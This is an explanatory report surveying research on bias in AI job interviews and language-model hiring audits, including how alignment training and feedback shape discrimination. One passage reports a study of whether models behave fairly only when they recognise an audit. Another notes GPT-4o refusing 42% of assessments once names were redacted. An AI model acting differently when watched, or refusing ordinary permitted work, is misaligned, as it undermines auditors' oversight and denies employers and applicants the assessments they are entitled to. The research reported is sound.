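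Researchers assigned 2,535 applicants to an asynchronous interview, 94 to a live online interview with a person, and 667 to a control group with no interview. The asynchronous interviews were audio or video, and either AI or a person assessed them. Compared with the control group, the asynchronous interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points (a relative drop of about 53%), and the live interview reduced it by 17 points. Many of the best-qualified applicants left.

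Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the asynchronous interview. It is hard to say whether the recorded format caused this gap, because only about 40 women and 50 men received a live interview. In a group that small, the margin of error on a gender gap would be almost 20 points in either direction.

To find out why people left, Avery and colleagues described the hiring process to more than 600 people who had shown interest in the jobs. These people assumed that an employer would invite more candidates to a recorded interview than to a live one, so they expected more competition. They also considered the recorded process less fair.

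An earlier pair of experiments was more encouraging for women. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that using AI to assess applicants for technology jobs narrowed the gender gap in completed applications. Survey answers suggested that more women completed applications partly because they expected less bias from an AI than from a human.

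The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the hiring process. Replacing a human assessor with an AI may encourage women to apply, while requiring them to record answers alone may discourage them. An employer that makes both changes at once could see either effect, or neither if they cancel out. Employers should therefore be cautious about advice that "AI hiring" attracts or deters women in general.

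Adaptive interviews also have high dropout rates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job. Only about 25% of the applicants invited to a 30–40 minute interview with an adaptive AI completed it. Gender, résumé quality, education and experience helped to predict who dropped out, but together they explained less than 1% of the variation.

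That figure is compatible with a substantial gap between groups, even though it makes demographic differences sound negligible. If two groups were the same size, and 29% of one and 21% of the other completed the interview, group membership would explain only about 0.9% of the variation in completion. By the same calculation, the 5.1-point gap that Avery and colleagues found explains only about 0.3%. Comparing completion rates directly is a better way to judge whether an AI interview deters women.

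### How AI and human assessors scored the same people

Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 completed asynchronous interviews. The AI scored women higher and men lower than the recruiters did. It also scored applicants from under-represented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic Americans, higher and white and Asian applicants lower. In shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of applicants from under-represented minorities was over 7 points higher.

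For women, this difference is larger than the effect of their higher dropout rate. About 44% of the original applicants were women, and a 5.1-point gap in completion would reduce their share to about 41% of those who finished. So an employer that already used asynchronous interviews could shortlist considerably more women by switching from human to AI assessment, at least with this tool and these jobs.

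People considered the recorded process unfair, and women were more likely to abandon it. But women who finished did better with the AI assessor than with the human ones, so a woman who withdrew because she expected the AI to be biased could have been avoiding the more favourable assessor.

The two assessors disagree, but the comparison doesn't show which one is biased. The recruiters may have undervalued women, the AI may have overvalued them, or both. Avery and colleagues checked applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI's scores predicted employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. They also found that recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and that a first answer influenced how recruiters scored later ones.

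Better prediction counts in the AI's favour, but the AI could be better at ranking men against men and women against women while still scoring one gender too high. Researchers could check this by comparing the later success of women and men with the same AI score. If the women were less successful, the tool might be overrating them, though discrimination by other employers could produce the same result.

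In the 2024 experiments, human evaluators also rated women lower, and the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. This is direct evidence that an AI's output can change how people judge a group. Here the change helped women, but evaluators who follow fair scores may also follow biased ones. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci estimate that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less gender diversity than having no AI.

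### Varying the interviewer's identity

No published field experiment appears to have varied an AI interviewer's voice, accent, or apparent race or sex. Lau and colleagues varied race and sex, but for an imaginary job. In the Philippine experiment, every applicant in the AI group spoke to Anna. The name suggests a woman, but at least one applicant referred to the AI as "he/she". Comparing Anna with the human recruiters can't isolate the effect of apparent gender, because they differed in many other ways.

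The missing test of the AI's gender would be easy to add to a field experiment like this one. If the company had given the AI a male name and voice for half of the applicants in the AI group, the experiment would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points in offer rates between the two voices. Social identity theory would predict that the voice affects women and men differently, and the experiment could have detected a difference of about 1.7 points between those effects with the same power. Varying the voice would also be easier to justify ethically than randomizing rejections, since a company has to choose some voice and human recruiters would still make the decisions.

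Poets and Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* lists voice personalization among the follow-up experiments that Jabarian's team is planning. Depending on what the team personalizes, this could be the first field test of an AI interviewer's identity. Accent would be a good feature to test first because, in Jones and Zellou's experiment, it affected students' ratings of a computer tutor more clearly than the sex of the voice did.

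## Audits that compare otherwise identical candidates

A paired audit uses invented candidates. If two applications are identical except for the name, and only one leads to an interview, ability can't be the reason. Avery and colleagues compared real applicants, who may have differed in ability, so their comparison could not show whether the AI tool or the recruiters were biased.

### How a paired audit works

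Economists first used the method on human employers. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each under a name that Americans tend to associate with either Black or white people. Employers called back roughly 6.5% of the Black-named applicants and 9.7% of the white-named ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

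An employer might notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so field researchers have to send comparable résumés and assign the names at random. Researchers auditing a language model can send the same résumé twice, because the model processes each request separately. They make two copies of a candidate profile that differ only in the name, submit each with the same job advertisement and instructions, and record the answers. They repeat this for thousands of advertisements.

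Suppose an auditor submits 100 pairs, and the model calls back 30 of the white-named candidates and 24 of the Black-named ones. The callback gap is 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points. The impact ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80, which is at the common warning level in US practice. If another model calls back 90 and 84, the gap is still 6 points, but the impact ratio is 0.93. The ratio can make a disparity look minor when nearly everyone gets a callback, even though this second model rejects 16 Black-named candidates and only 10 white-named ones.

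Researchers also calculate impact ratios for real applicants, who are not matched on qualifications. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested several models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with the names removed. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6% of Asian candidates above the cut-off, compared with 59.3% of Native American candidates, an impact ratio of 0.77. The groups may have differed in experience, so this does not show that GPT-4o treated equally qualified people differently. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a hiring-software company whose product had the best ratios for race in the study.

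### Fourteen models and a change of direction

Gao and colleagues applied the paired method to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings in the US, making 24,024 pairs. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. They gave it the candidate's education and work history, but for the advertised job they gave only the employer, title, location and date, with no description.

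The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It called back only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The callback gap comes entirely from the difference between these two numbers:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

White-named candidates received one more callback than Black-named candidates for every 47 pairs. A Black-named candidate who applied for all 6,006 jobs would receive about 128 fewer callbacks than an otherwise identical white-named candidate, out of roughly 5,500.

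Gao and colleagues describe this as reproducing the gap from field experiments. The gaps are similar in percentage points, but GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in Boston and Chicago. However, it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

None of the 13 later models favoured white-named candidates. Nine favoured Black-named ones, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no reliable gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names in 13 of the models, using twice as many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and two showed no reliable gap. The table gives some of the results, with "n.s." marking gaps that do not differ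 reliably from zero.

| Model | Release | White minus Black gap (points) | Black–white pairs with different decisions | Male minus female gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
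| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | 7.4% | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

Most of these gaps are small when measured by the impact ratio. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only about a quarter of candidates. Its 5.8-point gap in favour of women gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, the only result in the audit below 0.8.

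Names can also affect individual decisions when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b reached different decisions in almost 12% of the Black–white pairs, but these favoured the two groups about equally often. Some of the differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Comparing two white names, or two Black ones, would show how many of the differences are noise, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

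The claim that bias reversed between model generations depends on a single model from 2023, which approved nearly every candidate. The evidence that most recent models lean slightly towards Black and female candidates is stronger, because models from several companies show the same lean. GPT-4o-mini, which ran the avatar in Lau and colleagues' interview experiment, is one of these models. It is unknown whether that lean affected the avatar's follow-up questions.

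### The effect of alignment training

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training caused the reversal. A base model has only learned to continue text. In alignment training, developers train it further on selected examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and conforms to social norms. But successive models also differ in size and in the text they learned from, so comparing generations cannot isolate the effect of alignment training.

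Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared the same models before and after alignment. They tested 29 models, 20 aligned and nine base, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 résumés from public labour-market data. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, and a block of text stated these attributes explicitly. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

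The two candidates in a pair also differed in qualifications, so this is not a paired audit in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on each choice:

log(odds of choosing A over B) = group effects + effects of differences in qualifications + effect of the order of presentation

Among the aligned models, being female raised the odds of selection by 13% and being Black by 8%, while having a disability lowered them by 6%. In 100 choices between an equally qualified woman and man, a typical model would pick the woman about 53 times. It would pick a Black candidate over an equally qualified white one about 52 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one about 48 times. The advantage for women was roughly as large as the advantage from an extra year of education. All 20 aligned models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates,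 but disability raised the odds of selection in some models and lowered them in others.

Human employers behave differently. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments, which found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than comparable white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women received 4% more than men. The human and AI figures are not strictly comparable, because employers can call back both candidates or neither, but the models had to choose one.

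Across ten pairs of base and aligned models, alignment training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. But it also made the effects of education, experience and skills 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The base models chose almost at random, so nothing influenced their choices much. Any training that made the choices more consistent would have enlarged every effect, even if it taught the models nothing about race, gender or disability.

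A fairer measure may be how much group membership counts relative to qualifications. By a rough calculation from the published averages, alignment training increased the relative advantage for women and Black candidates by a tenth to a half, and reduced the relative penalty for disabled candidates by at least a quarter. The claim that alignment worsens discrimination against disabled people is therefore weaker than the headline percentages suggest. The absolute effects still matter to applicants, though, because employers use aligned models.

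Wang and colleagues also investigated why disabled candidates did worst. They examined 110,295 safety-related examples in the alignment data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. In the final layers of the largest Olmo model, alignment also shifted the effect of a disability label towards rejection and the effects of gender and race labels towards selection. The shortage of examples about disability may help explain the result, but the three groups differ in many other ways. Retraining the model with more material on disability would test this explanation directly.

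*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten models before and after alignment. The aligned versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The models' decisions also became more alike, probably because they all gave more weight to skills and college major. As a result, the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If employers use different models that agree this closely, an applicant whom one model rejects has less chance of success with the others.

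### Stereotypes and uniform preferences

A model applies a stereotype when it matches a group to a kind of job, for example by favouring women for nursing and men for engineering. If it favours women by the same amount for every job, it has a uniform preference instead. The average callback gap cannot distinguish the two, and it can miss a stereotype altogether when preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

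An audit might give a model 100 nursing vacancies and 100 engineering vacancies, each with an equally qualified woman and man. If the model picks the woman for 87 vacancies of each kind, it strongly favors women but does not sort the sexes into different jobs. If it picks the woman for 80 of the nursing jobs and 20 of the engineering jobs, its overall gap is zero because it chooses women half the time, but it strongly favors women for nursing and men for engineering.

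The dissimilarity index measures this separation. For each occupation, it compares the share of all selected women who are in that occupation with the share of all selected men who are. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. The first model scores 0. The second scores ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, which means that 60% of the selected women would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution.

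Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used this index in an audit of six mid-sized open models. They showed each model 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked it to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The share of recommendations that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Google's Gemma. To measure stereotyping separately, they adjusted each model's threshold until it chose the woman for half of the advertisements.

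After this adjustment, the index ranged from 21% to 38%. Gemma, which chose women most often, had the highest score, meaning it also sorted them most strongly into particular occupations. Most models also recommended women for lower-paid work. The jobs for which Ministral chose women paid, on average, less than half as much as those for which it chose men. Advertisements that mentioned empathy made Meta's Llama-3.1 more likely to recommend a woman, while mentions of supervision or aggression made it more likely to recommend a man.

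Newer and larger models seem to have more uniform preferences, at least in their decisions. In the 177-occupation study, the advantage for women grew with an occupation's pay, the reverse of the usual stereotype. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese on applications for jobs as doctors, nurses, finance managers and secretaries. The models gave women's names higher scores for all four jobs. The advantage was largest for secretaries but smallest for nurses, so stereotypes do not explain it well.

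A model can have stereotyped associations even when its hiring decisions do not show them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to invent names for people in various occupations. Fewer than 1 in 400 of the invented orthopaedic surgeons had a woman's name, compared with more than 90% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists. But when the same models scored identical résumés under different American names, three of the four showed no significant score differences between groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

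Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found a similar split in ten leading models. When forced to choose between a man and a woman, the models mostly favoured women, but the text they wrote freely remained stereotyped. An AI interviewer both writes questions and scores answers, so an audit of the scores alone could miss stereotypes in the questions.

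### Why audits disagree

The age and size of the models explain some of the disagreement between audits, but the same model can also look fair in one test and biased in another, partly because some tests force it to choose between candidates. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on résumés that differed only in signs of ethnic or cultural background. When the models had to choose between a candidate of Anglo background and one of another background, the impact ratio was 0.39, which would normally indicate severe discrimination against the non-Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, most models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

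When a model must choose between two otherwise identical candidates, even a negligible preference is enough to decide the result. The order of presentation also has more influence. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested chose whichever candidate came first, while all four models tested by Roy and colleagues were better at picking the stronger résumé when it came second. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake an order effect for racial bias.

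Asking for a yes or no has the opposite weakness, because it can hide real differences. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs. When models scored the candidates from 0 to 100, the scores fell for nearly every job. But when the question was whether to shortlist the candidate, one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, became less likely to say yes for only two jobs. If yes-or-no answers barely change when qualifications are missing, they are unlikely to reveal a small effect of a name.

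Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate, shortlist and rank the same candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the callback gap between Black-named and white-named candidates was 0.2 points, and a candidate's position in the list affected the ranking at least as much as membership in any group did.

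Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether realistic context matters. In some rankings, the four candidates were identical except for their names. The models tied them all and, when asked in a separate session what the request was for, usually identified a test of fairness. In other rankings, the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, and the models almost never volunteered that it was a fairness test. An earlier study of charitable aid had found much larger disparities in disguised tests, but the disguised hiring rankings showed no racial effect, even after the researchers added many more. This is some reassurance that models don't behave well only when they recognize an audit, although it comes from just 12 basic résumés.

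The wording of the job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models on advertisements that used either assertive words such as "competitive" or cooperative words such as "supportive". Assertive advertisements lowered the scores of female candidates. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale from 0, where two sets of scores overlap completely, to 1, where they do not overlap at all. But the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the models may have reacted to the job rather than the language.

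Their test of race kept the titles the same. Replacing a commitment to equal opportunity with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates, with effect sizes from 0.65 to 0.76. The models were rating how well the job suited the candidate, so the phrases may have served as a warning about the employer. A job-matching service that scored jobs this way would still show non-white candidates fewer vacancies.

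The effect of country is hard to isolate because audits in different countries usually test different models. Most models favoured men when tested with the Indian advertisements, but all the models tested were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Larger models favoured women in American audits and also in Japan, where the average difference was 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. For the Japanese audit, Hoffstedde and colleagues converted existing English-language résumés into the standard Japanese format, which changed the language and setting but not the careers. Audits also differ in the groups they compare. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other Indian surnames, and found no overall difference in scores.

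Audits also differ in how they signal group membership. Some state it outright, which is clear but unlike most real applications. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, gave 18 models a one-line description of each applicant, such as "a young White man", followed by fixed qualifications. For an operations manager job, the models rated women 0.37 points higher than men on a 100-point scale, and Black applicants 1.14 points higher than white ones.

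The group in Chupilkin's title scored 3.66 points below Black women with degrees. A degree alone raised scores by 2.13 points, so more than half of that gap reflects education rather than race or gender. Employers may reasonably take a degree into account.

Names are more realistic than labels but also convey other information, such as social class. Removing the name eliminated nearly all the advantage for women in the Japanese audit, whereas instructing the models to ignore gender made little difference. However, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the applications after a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder.

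Removing names also does not make an application anonymous. Chen and Xiao's résumés had no names and listed the same language skills, but the models still identified the candidate's background about three-quarters of the time from details such as community activities. Even so, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

These differences make it risky to rank models by fairness. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Most of the tests detected gender bias, but their results on which models were most biased matched no better than chance. An employer that chooses a model because it scored best on one test may find that it scores poorly on another.

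### The newest models

Few audits cover models from the second half of 2026. The newest models with a published audit appear to be OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested both in November. It had them score 572 real résumés for 11 jobs, then added either a name or an explicit statement of gender, ethnicity or region of origin. These additions had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or rankings.

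The models' shortlists varied between runs even when the résumés were unchanged. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the original résumés seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. On average, a run with GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the candidates shortlisted by average score, and a run with GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. For an applicant near the cut-off, this random variation matters more than any effect of a name that the audit could detect.

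This inconsistency also makes bias harder to find. The audit included JEV, a system that returns probabilities instead of text and gives almost the same scores every time. JEV's scores showed small but significant effects, the largest of which was 0.37 points out of 100. GPT-6 Luna's estimated effects were of similar size, but its scores varied about eight times as much between runs, so the audit could not distinguish those effects from chance. The lack of a significant result is therefore not evidence that GPT-6 Luna is fairer than JEV. Averaging many runs for each résumé would make the estimates more precise and would be a sensible precaution for employers.

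### From a model's answer to a hiring decision

An audit measures a model's answer to a prompt, and an employer may use that answer in many ways. The models Chupilkin tested gave the average candidate almost 95 points out of 100. A difference of one point would hardly matter to an employer that interviews everyone above 80, but it could determine who makes a shortlist of five. A recruiter may also overrule the model or follow it without question.

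Commercial tools add their own instructions, scoring rules and filters to a model, and these could reduce a bias or introduce a new one. An audit of the underlying model is useful for deciding what to check in the finished product, but can't replace testing that product.

Nearly all of these audits also test documents rather than conversations. An auditor can give a screener the same résumé twice, but two interviews with an adaptive agent soon diverge. Submitting one finished transcript under two names would test how the system scores interviews, but it would miss any bias in the questions the agent asked.

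## Biases that arise during an interaction

A paired audit gives a model one request at a time and tests for preferences it already has. A model could pass such an audit and still start treating groups differently once an employer uses it. If it learns how earlier hires turned out, it may generalize about whole groups from a few people. It may also infer an applicant's background from her name, dialect or accent and respond to her differently, even though nobody told it which group she belongs to.

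### Learning a stereotype from feedback

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback with a game that psychologists designed to study how people form stereotypes. The language model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Because the groups are invented, the model should have no stereotypes of them at the start.

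The game lasts 40 rounds. In each round, the model is given one job opening and picks one of four new applicants, one from each village. It is then told whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The model is instructed to make as many good hires as possible, but is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding in every job.

The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, for example, while janitors and dishwashers rank low on both. The stratification index measures how strongly the model sends each group to particular classes:

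Stratification index = average over runs of [2 − average over groups of H]

H = −Σ (p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires that fall in a given class. H is the entropy, which measures in bits how widely the group is spread across classes. With four classes, its maximum is 2. If half of the Tufa hires are in one class and half in another, H = −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1, so the group scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Scores range from 0 for a group spread evenly over all four classes to 2 for a group confined to one.

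The table's last column shows a simple case equivalent to each score, in which every group has one main class and its remaining hires are spread evenly over the other three classes.

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index | Equivalent share of hires in the main class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | – |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 76% |
| Frontier models, on average | 1.39 | 90% |
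| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment does not score 0, because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten jobs rarely divide evenly. The human score comes from 200 online workers who had played the game in an earlier study.

To check that the models had no initial preferences, Wu and colleagues also gave them games with a single vacancy and pooled 400 such decisions for each model and prompt style. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They describe this as well below the random score of 0.25, but that score applies to 40 hires. With 400, random assignment would give an index of only about 0.02, so some models probably did begin with slight associations between the invented names and kinds of job. Associations that weak cannot by themselves produce an index above 1, though feedback may have amplified them.

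### Settling too early

Anyone who chooses repeatedly has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing whatever has worked so far). Suppose the model hires an Aima as a doctor and she succeeds. It now has a reason to choose an Aima for the next medical vacancy, and that hire will probably succeed too. After a few rounds, its record contains several successful Aima doctors and no Tufa doctors.

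A bias that starts with an early failure is harder to correct. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a model that hired a doctor who was unsuccessful, then avoided that person's whole group for medical jobs and hired its members as janitors instead. Once the model stops hiring doctors from a group, it gets no new evidence that could correct the bias.

In this game, however, sorting people by village doesn't reduce the model's expected successes. A model that always hires Aimas as doctors can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, the same as one that picks at random. The sorting is unfair to the applicants, but it isn't a mistake by the standard the model was given.

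Other experiments suggest that models also settle early when doing so worsens their results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one of which was better. The agents typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds and often chose the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two options that gave rewards equally often, about one time in four. People divided their choices evenly between the two. When set to produce their most predictable output, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after only 3% of losses.

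That last result does not fit well with the story of the unsuccessful doctor, in which a single failure changed the model's choice. A model may overreact to a failure in one task and ignore repeated failures in another, but in both cases it settles on a choice based on very little evidence.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the groups really did differ. Each group succeeded 90% of the time in its best class of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, but the task may have been too hard. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about 100 hires for each combination of group and job class, and 40 rounds allow only two or three, so even perfect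 exploration would have done little better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues compared successive generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and different sizes of Llama and Qwen, and found that newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly. They suggest that more capable models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, which helps with most problems but is harmful when the outcomes are due to chance. Newer models do better than older ones on standard bias tests, but those tests ask isolated questions, so an employer can't assume that a model that does well on them will stay fair once it starts learning from results. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued in the second half of 2026.

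### What reduces the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. In some conditions the model answered directly, and in others it reasoned in writing first.

| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Every applicant succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90% | Lower, but unevenly: Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when answering directly and 0.31 when reasoning first |
| Success rates vary realistically by job, from 6% to 87% | GPT-4o, the fairest model at 10%, scored 0.82 directly and 0.60 with reasoning |
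| The model also learns each person's age and education | Fell by 0.70 on average |
| The model also learns each person's hair colour and tattoo shape | Fell by 0.42 on average |
| The prompt asks for fairness or describes fairness as a value | Sometimes lower, but much less than with a reward |
| The model earns a bonus for variety | Below the random score for almost every model except Gemini |

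The results for personal details come from a version of the game in which the model settled refugees in Canadian cities. Age and education plausibly affect how well someone adapts to a city, so the model could use them instead of ethnicity to explain successes and failures. This is fairly encouraging for hiring, because real applications contain plenty of relevant information. But Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 in that version, so extra information does not always stop a model from relying on a person's group.

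The bonus for variety depended on how many people from the same group the model had already hired for that class of job:

Bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that class)

The first Aima hired for a class of job earns a bonus of 1 point, the second earns ½, the third ⅓, and so on. Filling ten openings in a class from a single group would earn about 2.9 bonus points, while dividing them as evenly as possible among the four groups would earn about 6.7. The model also gets about nine points for successful hires either way, so the bonus makes an even spread a much better strategy.

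The bonus gave the models an incentive to spread the jobs out, which explains why their distribution was more even than random assignment would produce. The even distribution doesn't show that the models had stopped drawing conclusions about the groups. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires when each group really was suited to a different class of job. In many countries, an employer that rewarded software for choosing people by ethnicity would risk breaking discrimination law.

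### From the game to an employer

The game shows that a model can develop a stereotype from experience rather than from its training data. An audit before the system goes into use would miss such a bias, so an employer whose system learns from its own results needs to repeat the audit later.

Whether this bias arises in real hiring depends first on whether the system retains information from earlier applications. Many tools handle each application separately, so one applicant's success can't affect the next applicant's chances. The risk arises when an employer stores the outcomes of earlier hires and includes them in the model's input or uses them to train it further.

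Feedback also takes much longer in real hiring. In the game, the model gets the result at once, while the Philippine recruitment company had to wait a month to find out whether a new recruit was still in the job. Delay would slow the process but might not prevent it, because an employer that hires three people from a small group in a year still has only three results to learn from. Like the model in the game, a real employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

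The game also lacks real consequences, which may exaggerate the effect. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), language-model agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points. In the typical model, the group label shifted allocations by about 6 points when the agents gave up nothing by giving points away, but by about 2 when they could keep the points instead. The experiment tested favouritism towards the agent's own group rather than stereotypes of others, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact scores from any such game.

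Experiments with invented groups don't show how feedback would interact with existing stereotypes. Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with the labels white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. The same groups tended to end up in the same jobs each time, which suggests that the models were mostly applying associations they already had.

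Feedback may not correct those associations. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), language models chose among three options, each with a fixed reward, so one try was enough to learn an option's value. Changing only the options' names could turn near-perfect choices into nearly the worst possible ones.

Arbitrary stereotypes would at least vary from one employer's system to the next, whereas existing ones could hold back the same applicants everywhere.

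### Inferring identity from a name

Removing group labels would make it harder for a model to learn about groups, but a language model can often infer the labels. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied how OpenAI's models respond to users' names, which ChatGPT can store and use in later conversations. They took the first messages from real chats, generated new responses as if the user had a different name, and used a language model to compare the responses.

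One user had asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user's name was given as Ashley, but rarely when it was given as Anthony. The difference disappeared when the message asked for "some" projects instead of "5". A single pair of responses, or a single wording, is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a group.

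Across all tasks, fewer than 0.1% of response pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype, after allowing for random variation. The rate was highest for story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo but stayed below 1% for the other models. Responses to men's and women's names did not differ significantly in accuracy or clarity. Reinforcement learning, a form of alignment training, reduced the biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

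These results are reassuring about ordinary chats with OpenAI's models, but less so about interviews. Most first messages to a chatbot give it little opportunity to stereotype, whereas an interviewer repeatedly decides how to respond to a person. Eloundou and colleagues also could not replay whole conversations, because changing the first response would change what the user wrote next. They varied only the name, so their test misses differences in how people write.

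A model's bias can also depend on what the employer asks it to do. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with men's or women's names. The models were more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay recommendations. This could matter in interviews that cover pay, as the AI interviews in the Philippines did. If the system suggested a lower figure to women, they might ask for less, and the employer's records would show only that women had lower expectations.

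Names are only one signal of identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes that results depend on which signal researchers use. A system that treats applicants named Emily and Lakisha alike may still treat them differently based on how they speak.

### Dialect and accent

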